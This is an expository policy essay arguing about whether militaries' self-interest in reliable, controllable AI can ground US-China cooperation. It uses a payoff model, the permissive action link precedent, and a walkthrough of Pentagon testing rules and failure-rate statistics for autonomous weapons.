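# Military AI Reliability and Human Control as a Basis for Cooperation Between Rivals

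## The argument and the background it needs

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Xi was vaguer, asking only that AI stay under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xinhua, 2026). But Bessent's claim is a fair example of an older idea that armed forces have their own reasons to want AI that works and stays under command, so even rivals should be able to agree on it.

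Armed forces use AI, or are testing it, to sift intelligence, recommend targets, steer drones, advise commanders and do routine office work. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likens AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine. This breadth is much of the reason AI is hard to govern, since there is no single object to count or ban. Much of the recent interest is in machine learning, in which a program learns from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such programs can do very well in a laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change. For some military tasks, such as warning of a nuclear attack, there is also hardly any data to learn from. This unreliability is a problem for the military that buys the system long before it becomes one for diplomats.

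### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A military benefits from AI that is reliable, predictable and controllable.
2. It wants those properties whatever its rival does.
3. Each side is also safer when the other side's AI has them.
4. So the two can cooperate on these properties without either conceding anything.

Premise 1 is close to common sense. An air-defence battery that fires on its own side's aircraft endangers the forces it is meant to protect, and a commander who cannot recall a drone has lost some control over the operation. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, accordingly requires realistic trials of such weapons. It is less clear whether a military can achieve reliability and human control in software that learns, and know that it has done so. The evidence on premise 1 is therefore largely about testing and evaluation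 (T&E), which means running trials and judging their results to establish whether a system works as intended under realistic conditions.

Premise 2 is a stronger claim, because a military can benefit from careful testing and still give it up for speed. Game theorists call a choice a dominant strategy if it gives a player the best result whatever the other player does, and premise 2 amounts to the claim that safety is a dominant strategy for armed forces. A self-interested safety measure is a practice that reduces accidents or loss of control and that a military would adopt for its own benefit, whatever its rival does. Some practices clearly qualify. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical code. This review benefits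 the United States whatever China does, because bugs in American software endanger American crews.

The CNAS researchers were less sure about testing in general. They thought that militaries arguably put safety second when they risk falling behind, and that this fear could reinforce itself. If one country shortens its trials because it expects its rival to field a weapon first, and the rival does the same, both end up with weapons they have not properly tested. They suggested that such pressure may have hurried poison gas into use in the First World War. Project Agincourt, which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth created on 30 September 2026 to prepare a proposed command for autonomous warfare, offers a more recent hint. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, its staff will try out a purchasing process that stresses "rapid testing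 and fielding". That process still includes testing, so the quotation alone doesn't show that safety will come second. Assessing premise 2 requires evidence of how armed forces treat their own test rules in wartime and when they expect a rival to field weapons first.

Premise 3 concerns the other side's equipment. Countries have no general reason to want their enemies' missiles to work, so the case for the premise rests on accidents. Drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz when CNAS published in 2021, and a patrol drone that misreads a situation could start a fight that neither government wanted. Faulty analysis might do the same. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a US magazine on defence policy, the United States and China came close to war in the spring of 2026, during the American operation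 against Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false. The relevant evidence for premise 3 is therefore about which failures affect the other side and what happens when rival forces' uncrewed craft meet at close quarters.

Premise 4 is really the conclusion, and it needs two things that premises 1 to 3 do not supply. First, cooperation has to add something. If both armies would test their weapons anyway, an agreement to test them looks redundant, unless the spiral of shortened trials is real, in which case each side gains from learning that the other is testing properly. Second, cooperation has to pose little or no security risk to either side. A military must reveal something about its trials to reassure a rival, and a description of how a weapon fails is useful to anyone who wants to defeat it. The best evidence is what governments have done. It includes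 the stated US and Chinese policies on human control, the record of talks between the two governments, and the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding 2023 text that China has not joined.

### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose its targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the 2012 definition said "human operator"; the Pentagon dropped "human" in 2023 but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning barely changed. The definition does not require AI. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, arguably meets it, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.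 The Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, that attacks enemy radars. Weapons of this type search an area until their sensors detect a radio signal that matches a stored signature, then attack its source. The crew that launches one knows what kind of target it will hit, but not which radar, or exactly when and where. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that works on the laws of war, treated this gap in the user's knowledge as what separates autonomous weapons from others.

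An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends actions, including what to target, for a person who then decides. The sentry guns that some countries have installed along borders contain this kind of software. It picks out a human figure, and an operator has to verify the target and authorise the shot.

Neither category is new or rare. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 were autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition and 50 used automatic target recognition to advise an operator. Autonomous weapons were then understood to attack only objects, mostly incoming projectiles near ships and bases, and almost always under human supervision. Both the counts and that description are now dated. The ICRC (2026) has since warned of a trend towards looser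 limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use these weapons. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find and attack targets without a radio link to an operator.

Whether an AI system is a weapon or an adviser depends partly on the rules for using it. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can carry out an entire mission unaided, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. An army could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon by changing its settings and procedures, and an opponent watching from outside would probably see no difference. Requiring a person's approval also does little to separate weapon from adviser if that person has only a few seconds to decide and habitually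 accepts the machine's recommendations, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

### Reliability, predictability and controllability

People often run these three words together, and the argument depends on keeping them apart.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. The time or number of uses matters because the chance of at least one failure grows with it. If a munition has a 99 per cent chance of working on each launch and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred launches is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

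Predictability is the degree to which a given observer, the operator or an adversary, can foresee what a system will do. The ICRC distinguishes predictability, which concerns how a system will perform in a particular circumstance, from reliability, which measures how often it fails. An observer can also understand the process without knowing the outcome, or the reverse. An engineer may understand every line of the Harpy's targeting rules and still be unable to name the radar it will attack, because that depends on who switches on a radar at the time. Machine learning makes the process itself harder to understand. Tight limits on task, area and time make the consequences easier to foresee with either kind of system.

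Controllability is the ability of the people responsible for a system to direct, limit, stop or recall it. A human supervisor needs to know what the system is doing, have time to step in, and have a radio link or physical switch to do so. A stop button gives very little control over a weapon that finishes its attack in two seconds.

An imaginary loitering munition, designed to destroy air-defence radars and built in three versions, shows how the properties come apart:

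- One version destroys a radar in 98 launches out of 100. It chooses among dozens of radars by a learned procedure that nobody can interpret, and it carries no radio. It is reliable, but neither its crew nor the enemy can say what it will hit, and nobody can call it back.
- Another flies a fixed route to a fixed point, also without a radio, and has a defective fuse that almost never goes off. Anybody who knows the design can foretell the whole flight, including the disappointing end. It is predictable and nothing else.
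- In the last version an attentive operator has a sound data link and can abort the attack until the final moment. The recognition software mistakes lorries and weather stations for radars about half the time, in no pattern that anyone has found. It is controllable, though the operator will be busy.

These properties can also conflict. Radio jamming makes a remotely controlled drone less reliable, and the obvious fix is to let the drone finish its mission alone, which makes it less controllable. So a military that wants "safe" AI in the sense of premise 1 may have to choose which property to put first. Its rival will rank them differently, because a country under attack gains nothing when the attacker's munitions hit 98 times in 100, but it might benefit greatly from a link that lets the attacker abort a strike launched on a false alarm.

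### Confidence-building and arms control

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification, hotline or exchange of information, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting forces. Arms control limits forces, usually by treaty and often with inspections or other ways of detecting violations. New START, the last treaty that capped US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, was arms control, and it expired in February 2026. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, was a confidence-building measure. The Americans used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviets from misjudging US actions. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is perhaps the closest precedent for the AI proposals, since it governed how the two navies behaved near each other without limiting the size of either fleet.

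Steps of this kind are easier to agree on than treaties, but also easier to abandon. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The agreement had no enforcement mechanism to prevent this.

A self-interested safety measure becomes a confidence-building measure only when the rival learns of it and has some reason to believe what it hears. An army can test its drones for years in secret without reassuring anyone. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on what each side is willing to disclose.

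"Not a concession" matters politically because leaders in both capitals treat AI as central to national power. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, as War on the Rocks recounts. Nobody knows how large the military advantage from AI will be, so any limit might mean giving up a decisive one, and officials tend to read a proposed limit as an attempt to hold them back. Both governments resisted limits in the week of the Shenzhen summit. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to new US restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as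 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Even Bessent, in the interview where he separated human involvement from competition, insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead.

The main objection to the argument is that commanders will use a weapon sooner and in more places if it works, behaves as its operators expect and stays under command. The CNAS researchers favoured confidence-building measures, but acknowledged that properly functioning AI systems could still cause problems for international stability.

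## When a military gains from its rival's safety

Fred Teng, the president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, told the state newspaper China Daily that cooperation between the US and China on AI risks "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection" (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). This argument runs into the difficulty with premise 4, because people don't usually need an agreement to protect themselves.

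### A model with four numbers

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to adopt a safety measure, such as full trials before a new drone enters service. Four quantities describe the choice:

- a is the accident losses that a side avoids by adopting the measure.
- c is what adopting it costs that side in money, time and effort.
- e is the benefit to the rival, whose patrols are now less likely to come under fire by mistake.
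- d is the advantage that passes to the rival if only one side adopts, such as the months in which the rival's drones are flying and its own are still on the test range.

Payoffs are measured relative to the situation in which neither side adopts, where both get 0. If both adopt, each gets a − c + e, and neither gains an advantage over the other because both have slowed down. If only one side adopts, it gets a − c − d, while the other side doesn't incur c and gets e + d.

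If a side's rival adopts the measure, the side gets a − c + e by adopting and e + d by refusing. If the rival refuses, the side gets a − c − d by adopting and 0 by refusing. In both cases, adopting is better when a − c > d. When that condition holds, adopting is a dominant strategy, and premise 2 (that a military wants the measure whatever its rival does) is true of that measure. Both sides prefer joint adoption to joint refusal when a − c + e > 0, or a + e > c.

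The first condition omits e, the benefit to the rival, because a military deciding alone does not consider how its caution helps the other side.

Two sets of numbers, which are not estimates, illustrate the consequences. In the first set, a = 5, c = 2, e = 3 and d = 1. Each cell lists Side A's payoff first.

| Illustration 1 (d = 1) | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 6, 6 | 2, 4 |
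| A does not adopt | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B adopts, A gets 6 by adopting and 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 2 by adopting and 0 by refusing. So A adopts in either case. B reasons the same way, so both adopt and get 6 without communicating.

The second illustration raises d to 4 and leaves the rest alone.

| Illustration 2 (d = 4) | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
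| A does not adopt | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by refusing, whether B adopts (7 instead of 6) or refuses (0 instead of −1). Both refuse and get 0, although each would have got 6 if both had adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The measure prevents the same accidents at the same cost as before, and only the penalty for adopting it alone has changed.

An agreement can therefore change behaviour most when d is high, which is when the claim "we would do this regardless of our rival" is false. When d is low, the agreement changes nobody's decision. The claim that cooperation requires no sacrifice is therefore most accurate for the agreements that change least. With d = 4, a government that signs and complies gives up a chance at 7 and trusts its rival to do the same. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Zhu also cites, argues that the two countries can reduce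 shared risks without broad trust. That is right when d = 1, but when d = 4 they need some way to check each other's compliance.

### When a promise is enough

With d = 4, a bare promise does not solve the problem, since A still gains by breaking its promise while B keeps its own. It helps if the two sides face the same choice every year and any discovered violation ends the arrangement for good. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Compliance is worth 6/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth 7 once and nothing afterwards. Compliance is the better choice when δ is at least 1/7, or about 0.14, a condition that even a government that heavily discounts the future would meet.

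That calculation assumes that the victim notices the cheating within a year. If it stays hidden for ten years, the cheat gets 7 each year, and compliance is the better choice only when δ is at least 0.82. A government that expects a war or a change of leadership might well have a lower δ. So for measures of this type, how quickly each side can see what the other is doing matters at least as much as goodwill.

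The model also assumes that a side gains as much by getting ahead as it loses by falling behind, which may be wrong. An army that rushes a poorly tested drone into service may gain little, while its rival may dread being second. Suppose that adopting alone takes 4 from a side's payoff, but exploiting a rival's caution adds only 1. If B adopts, A now gets 6 by adopting and 4 by refusing, so it adopts. If B refuses, A gets −1 by adopting and 0 by refusing, so it refuses. Each side wants to match the other and would adopt if it were confident that the other would, so information can change behaviour without punishment.

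Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes US–China competition in AI in terms that fit this version. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) starts from the security dilemma, John Herz's 1950 term for a situation in which states make one another less secure by trying to protect themselves. Xiao traces the dilemma to uncertainty about others' intentions. If that is correct, exchanging information about testing could help a lot. If the payoff for cheating is really 7, it would help much less, because each side would have good reason to doubt the other's intentions. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and even officials in the same capital may disagree about them.

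### Three kinds of measure

The two conditions divide safety measures into those a military adopts anyway, those it adopts only if its rival does, and those that are not worth it to either side.

Strict human control over nuclear launch is probably the clearest example of a measure that governments adopt regardless of what their rivals do, because no leader wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. CNAS reasoned that if the United States wants this control for its own reasons, it need not verify other countries' behaviour before limiting itself. However, a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might want a machine that retaliates without them. The Soviet Union had as good a reason as anyone to want one. But according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, when Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode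 in the 1980s, the idea lacked sufficient support in the leadership, and the command system never operated that way. Xiao calls the understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a valuable precedent. It is good evidence that the two governments can state a shared interest, but poor evidence that stating it changed what either of them does.

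Two rival navies might each keep autonomous drones out of a disputed stretch of sea only if the other did the same. Both would then avoid accidental clashes, but a navy that held back alone would give its rival a large advantage by leaving the area to it. An agreement could therefore make a real difference, although CNAS adds that governments may see any such restraint as weakening their territorial claims. Compliance would be fairly easy to observe, since a drone is either in the area or not.

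A rule that uncrewed submarines must stay in constant radio contact, so that their operators can always recall them, is an example of a measure that is worthwhile for neither side. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the vessel would have to keep an antenna at or near the surface and would lose the concealment that is the point of a submarine. Both navies would probably lose more than a + e, so they would have nothing to negotiate.

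In these examples the two rivals are alike, but real rivals seldom are. CNAS gives the example of prize law, the old rules on how warships could attack and seize other ships. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow those rules, which exposed them to attack. Britain depended on imports by sea and had much to gain from German compliance, but the disadvantage to Germany was too great, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A measure can pass the test for the two sides taken together and still fail because most of the burden falls on one of them.

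An agreement can add something to a measure that both sides would adopt anyway, because part of e, the benefit to the rival, depends on what the rival knows. A drone that does not fire by mistake protects the other side's sailors whether or not their admirals know how well its makers tested it, but it reassures the admirals only if they know. Soviet nuclear forces in peacetime were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order until the leadership had sent a preliminary command, and the whole system leaned towards delayed retaliation. Podvig recounts that Moscow never tried to explain these principles to Washington. The United States took the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s for an attempt to gain a first-strike capability, and it was considerably sceptical of the Soviet pledge of 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union therefore got little diplomatic value from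 a safeguard that it wanted for its own purposes.

Podvig allows that an explanation might not have worked either. Declarations are easy to make, so a rival learns little from them, as the reception of the 1982 pledge suggests. Common standards could help somewhat, because a rival can learn more from the claim "we tested it" if both armies have agreed what a test must include. CNAS proposed international standards for testing military AI for roughly this reason, but accepted that nobody could enforce or verify them.

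### Permissive action links

Rivals have occasionally gone further and helped each other with safety technology. The best-known case involves permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the 1960s the United States disclosed the idea to the Soviet Union. The purpose was to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND. The United States stood to benefit because a missile launched by a mutinous Soviet officer would have done as much damage to an American city as one launched on orders.

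The model can represent this as one side paying to lower the other's costs. In the first illustration, suppose the lock would cost the rival 5 instead of 2 because it has to invent the device. Then a − c is 0, which is less than d, so the rival refuses to adopt the lock, and the side that already has it gets 2. If that side shares the design and the rival's cost falls to 2, the rival adopts the lock and both get 6. The helper gains 4, which is e + d, so it should be willing to help as long as helping costs it less than that, even if the rival gives nothing in return.

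The United States did not offer everyone the same help. RAND reports that US policymakers decided against sharing PALs with Pakistan because they feared that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. Cooperation with China also failed to develop, although circumstances tended to favour it in both cases. RAND attributes much of the difference to the fact that American and Soviet specialists had dealt with each other before, while a lack of earlier engagement hampered cooperation with China and Pakistan. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of such transfers by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, also stresses ties between technical experts.

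The explanation is plausible. Engineers who know each other can judge what the other wants to learn from a question, and they may find ways to explain a safety device without explaining the bomb. Still, the explanation rests on a handful of cases, with the United States as the donor in each, and the Pakistani case has at least two explanations. If Washington thought that a lock would make Pakistani weapons more dangerous, it might have made no difference if the two countries' engineers had known each other better. The Chinese case also involved existing scientific ties. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began scientific cooperation after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended it to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. If missing ties were the obstacle, they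 must have been more specific ties, presumably between people who worked on weapons.

The effect of the American disclosure is also hard to judge. Soviet leaders had centralised control of nuclear weapons from the start, at first because the earliest bombs were stored as components and needed specialist crews to assemble them. From 1958 a separate directorate of the defence ministry looked after the weapons and released them only on orders from above. Podvig writes that blocking devices similar to PALs came "much later". He also warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary, so a gap in it does not prove that the disclosure had no effect. But Moscow evidently had its own reasons for wanting control over its weapons and had found other ways to get it. The PAL case is therefore better evidence that a state will help a rival than that the help makes much difference.

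If earlier ties do matter, the current position is not encouraging. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing a decade ago. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject (NTI, 2026). Experts without government mandates still meet, and did so at the centre in July 2026.

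### From warhead locks to software

AI resembles the PAL case in that a failure on one side can hurt the other. RAND lists geopolitical crises caused by malfunctioning autonomous military systems among the risks that may require cooperation. It also concludes that American and Chinese specialists should get to know one another now, before anyone needs something specific from the relationship.

The analogy is weaker on the technology itself. A lock on a warhead does not make the explosion any larger. Many techniques for making AI safer also make it more capable, or can serve ends that the donor dislikes. RAND gives three examples:

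- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It works equally well whether the raters reward respect for liberty or loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party.
- A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also serve to train a model to carry them out.
- Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, largely so that engineers can vouch for it. In a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which are no safer but would suit developers who are short of advanced chips.

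In the model, the side that shares such a technique loses part of its technical lead, and this loss may exceed the e + d it stands to gain. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques on their own eventually. RAND accepts this but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has pointed to a different problem with the comparison. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) reports his view that nuclear weapons were easier to contain because they cannot copy themselves or alter the code that controls them. Commanders also increasingly depend on computers for the information behind their decisions, whereas no one uses a nuclear weapon to decide whether to launch one. A PAL guards one act, the use of the weapon, but a force that uses AI to interpret radar, rank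 targets and steer drones has no equivalent single point to guard. The analogy works best for narrow controls on narrow acts, such as a code that an operator must enter before a drone can arm its warhead. Such a device reveals little about how the drone recognises a target.

RAND prefers to avoid technical matters and discuss topics such as risk management and incident reporting. Xiao, writing from the Chinese side, similarly suggests safety principles and best practices as areas of low sensitivity. Such exchanges reveal less, but they probably also do less to make any particular weapon safer.

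### Is a rival's failure an advantage?

Everything so far has assumed that e is positive, so that each side gains when the other becomes more careful. Danzig made the case for this in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He expected complex and opaque technologies to produce accidents, and he thought the American military would sometimes lose control of what it had built. Superiority over rivals does not remove that danger, because it deters attacks but not mistakes. Superiority also tends not to last, because new technology spreads, often to countries whose safety standards are lower and less well funded than American ones. Danzig concluded that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their systems, through measures such as agreed reporting and common contingency plans, because what others release by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs".

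His examples there are pathogens, radiation, computer viruses and AI systems. The first three spread, so a country has reason to want its enemy's virus laboratory to be well sealed. Whether the argument applies to military AI depends on the system. A cyberweapon that escapes its intended network is much like a pathogen, but a target-recognition program that mistakes lorries for tanks does not spread, and it may mainly harm the army that bought it.

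One objection to cooperation is that a rival's failures are an advantage. If Chinese missiles miss and Chinese drones crash, American forces are safer, so it would make no sense to help fix them. RAND does not welcome Chinese accidents, but it takes seriously the worry that more controllable AI could make China "a more formidable competitor", just as better brakes may let a driver go faster. It also warns that a small improvement in safety could persuade Chinese commanders to use systems that are still unreliable in places where they might start a crisis. CNAS had earlier raised a similar concern about testing. If the United States publishes how it runs good trials, potential adversaries can learn to field weapons that work better, so someone has to judge whether effective enemy AI is worse than accident-prone enemy AI.

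In the model, this objection means that e is negative. If a = 5, c = 2 and d = 1 as before, but each side loses 4 when the other's weapons improve, both sides still adopt the measure because a − c is greater than d. Each then gets 5 − 2 − 4 = −1, so both are less secure than if neither had adopted it, even though each acted sensibly. Premise 2 can therefore be true of a measure while premise 3, that each side is safer when the other's AI works properly, is false.

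Whether e is positive depends on the kind of failure and on whether the two countries are at war. A mistaken shot in peacetime is bad for both governments, but in wartime a Chinese drone that cannot find its target is good for the Americans, unless it hits something that widens the conflict. Danzig's argument is therefore much stronger for the ability to stop or recall a weapon than for its accuracy, but unfortunately the same trials often improve both.

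## How testing and evaluation works and what it can show

Premise 1 is of little use to a military that cannot tell whether its AI is reliable, which is what testing and evaluation is meant to establish. The American process is the easiest to follow because the Pentagon publishes its rules. The example here is an imaginary drone that circles over an area for up to two hours, looking for mobile missile launchers with a camera and a recognition program trained on pictures. Without asking its operator, it dives on any launcher it finds.

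### From requirement to retest

The army that wants the drone must first turn a military need, such as destroying launchers before they fire, into testable requirements. These might be that the drone recognises a launcher from two kilometres away in rain and attacks nothing outside a box its operator draws on a map. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, so testers should join at this stage. Before formal development starts, three senior officials examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review, and they can stop the project. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer.

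In verification, testers check whether the engineers built what the specification describes, and record which requirements the drone meets. They can read the code that enforces the map box, but they can't read the recognition program in the same way, because it learned its rules from the training pictures. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that should stop at stop signs but actually stops at a certain shade of red. The vehicle would pass a trial in which nothing else is red.

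Validation checks whether the drone is fit for its task. A drone can meet its whole specification and still fail validation, perhaps because the specification did not mention that crews hide launchers under nets. The programme manager then has to get both the specification and the drone changed.

Developmental testing supplies much of the evidence for both judgments. Engineers run the tests under conditions they control. They first test the recognition program alone on large batches of simulated scenes, then add the camera and the flight computer, and finally conduct live flights on a closed range. The tests produce a list of faults and a description of the conditions in which the drone works. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the testing and assesses the risk of failures.

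In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone while an opposing force hides its launchers, sets out decoys and jams radio links. The army's operational test agency runs these trials, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation approves the plans for major programmes. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to hold back a set of data that the developers never see. This set includes kinds of scenes that were absent from the training data. Testers also measure how well the crew can predict the drone's actions and whether they notice when it misbehaves. The agency then reports whether the drone is effective and suitable for the people who will use it. For live-fire tests, which cover the damage a weapon does and how well it withstands attack, the director also approves how many test articles the programme buys, according to the Defense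 Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*.

Government lawyers examine whether the drone and its intended use comply with the law of war. They begin before formal development and must finish before fielding. To judge whether the drone distinguishes launchers from fuel tankers, they need the test results showing how often it confuses them. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) similarly presents testing as a practical way for the US military to use AI lawfully.

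Three officials then decide whether to field the drone. Two are the same as before, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. They check that the trials took place under realistic conditions, that operators have proper training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct bad behaviour.

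Once the drone is in service, the programme has to watch for data drift, a growing difference between the camera's images in the field and the images used to train the recognition program. Under the manual, testers support ways to shut the system down or return it to an earlier version if it performs badly. The manual also requires the programme manager to set criteria in advance for when the drone must be retested.

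### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the senior reviews and many of the testing duties. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Trump ordered an update in June 2026, so details may change.

The directive's testing section covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever process the Pentagon uses to buy them. Testers must use realistic conditions and assume that the enemy will adapt. They must look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed but which appears when parts of a system interact. They must also confirm that programmers can quickly adapt the algorithms to new data.

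Several events after initial operational testing can lead to new tests:

- After any change to the weapon, testers must check that critical safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible.
- A new or revised operating state, such as a new search mode, requires trials of the weapon's behaviour in that state.
- A change in how the weapon passes from one state to another may require new operational testing of the whole system. Letting the drone go straight from searching to attacking, without first tracking its target, might count.
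- A change in the operating environment requires more testing if the old results no longer give sufficient confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference.

The weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

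- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer might.

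These weapons must still go through the tests, but the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. An unarmed patrol drone could ram a rival's warship and start the kind of crisis that premise 3 is about, so it matters that the 2024 manual covers autonomous systems whether or not they carry weapons.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing section, so testing is still formally required. But a waiver removes the reviewers' check that the testing was good enough. Outsiders know little about how strict the reviews are in practice, because the Pentagon has disclosed very little about which weapons have been through them (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) calls it "largely unforthcoming").

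The directive also gives no number for how reliable a weapon must be. It requires "sufficient confidence", and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. Minimum thresholds are to be set under the supervision of the under secretary for research and engineering.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the drone attacks the wrong object with some unknown probability p on each flight, and that flights are independent of one another. The chance of n flights without a wrong attack is then (1 − p)^n. A larger p makes a clean record less likely, and statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would give such a record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value that survives is the 95 per cent upper bound:

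(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean flights | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 5,000 uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | about 475 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 | about 50 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 5 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 0.5 |

An army that wants to claim its drone makes at most one wrong attack per 1,000 flights needs about 3,000 test flights without a wrong attack. If one wrong attack occurs, it needs about 4,700 flights in total. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, an army that used the drone 5,000 times would expect about five wrong attacks, and the chance of at least one would be over 99 per cent. The true rate could be much lower, but 3,000 flights without a wrong attack can't show that it is.

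Only flights on which the drone could have made the mistake should count towards n. Three thousand flights over an empty desert would not show whether it confuses fuel tankers with launchers. Live attacks are also expensive because they destroy the drone. At a hypothetical $100,000 per drone, 3,000 attacks would cost $300 million, so an army would end most test flights before impact and learn less about the final seconds of an attack.

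### Why learned software breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes independent trials, conditions like those in war, and software that stays the same. Learned systems strain all of these assumptions.

The flights are not independent because every drone runs the same recognition program, and flights on the same day share the same light, weather and targets. In the extreme case, all flights on a given day succeed or fail together. Then 3,000 flights over 30 days amount to only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. Failures in service would also cluster. An army might see no wrong attacks for two years and then forty in an afternoon after the enemy repaints its lorries. Such a cluster would be much harder to explain to a rival as an accident than isolated failures would be.

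War also exposes a system to a different mix of inputs from the one it learned from or was tested on, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Suppose the drone goes wrong once in 10,000 flights over bare ground and once in 50 over snow, and only 30 of its 3,000 test flights take place over snow. It has about a 40 per cent chance of completing the tests without a failure. In a winter war, with half the flights over snow, it would go wrong about 50 times in 5,000 uses, ten times the supposed upper bound.

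Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and friendly forces. Thirty yes-or-no factors produce more than a billion. If failures arise only from pairs of factors, as few as eight well-chosen flights can include every combination of values for every pair. Such tests can find faults, but they don't measure how often faults occur, and a learned program may fail only when five or six factors coincide.

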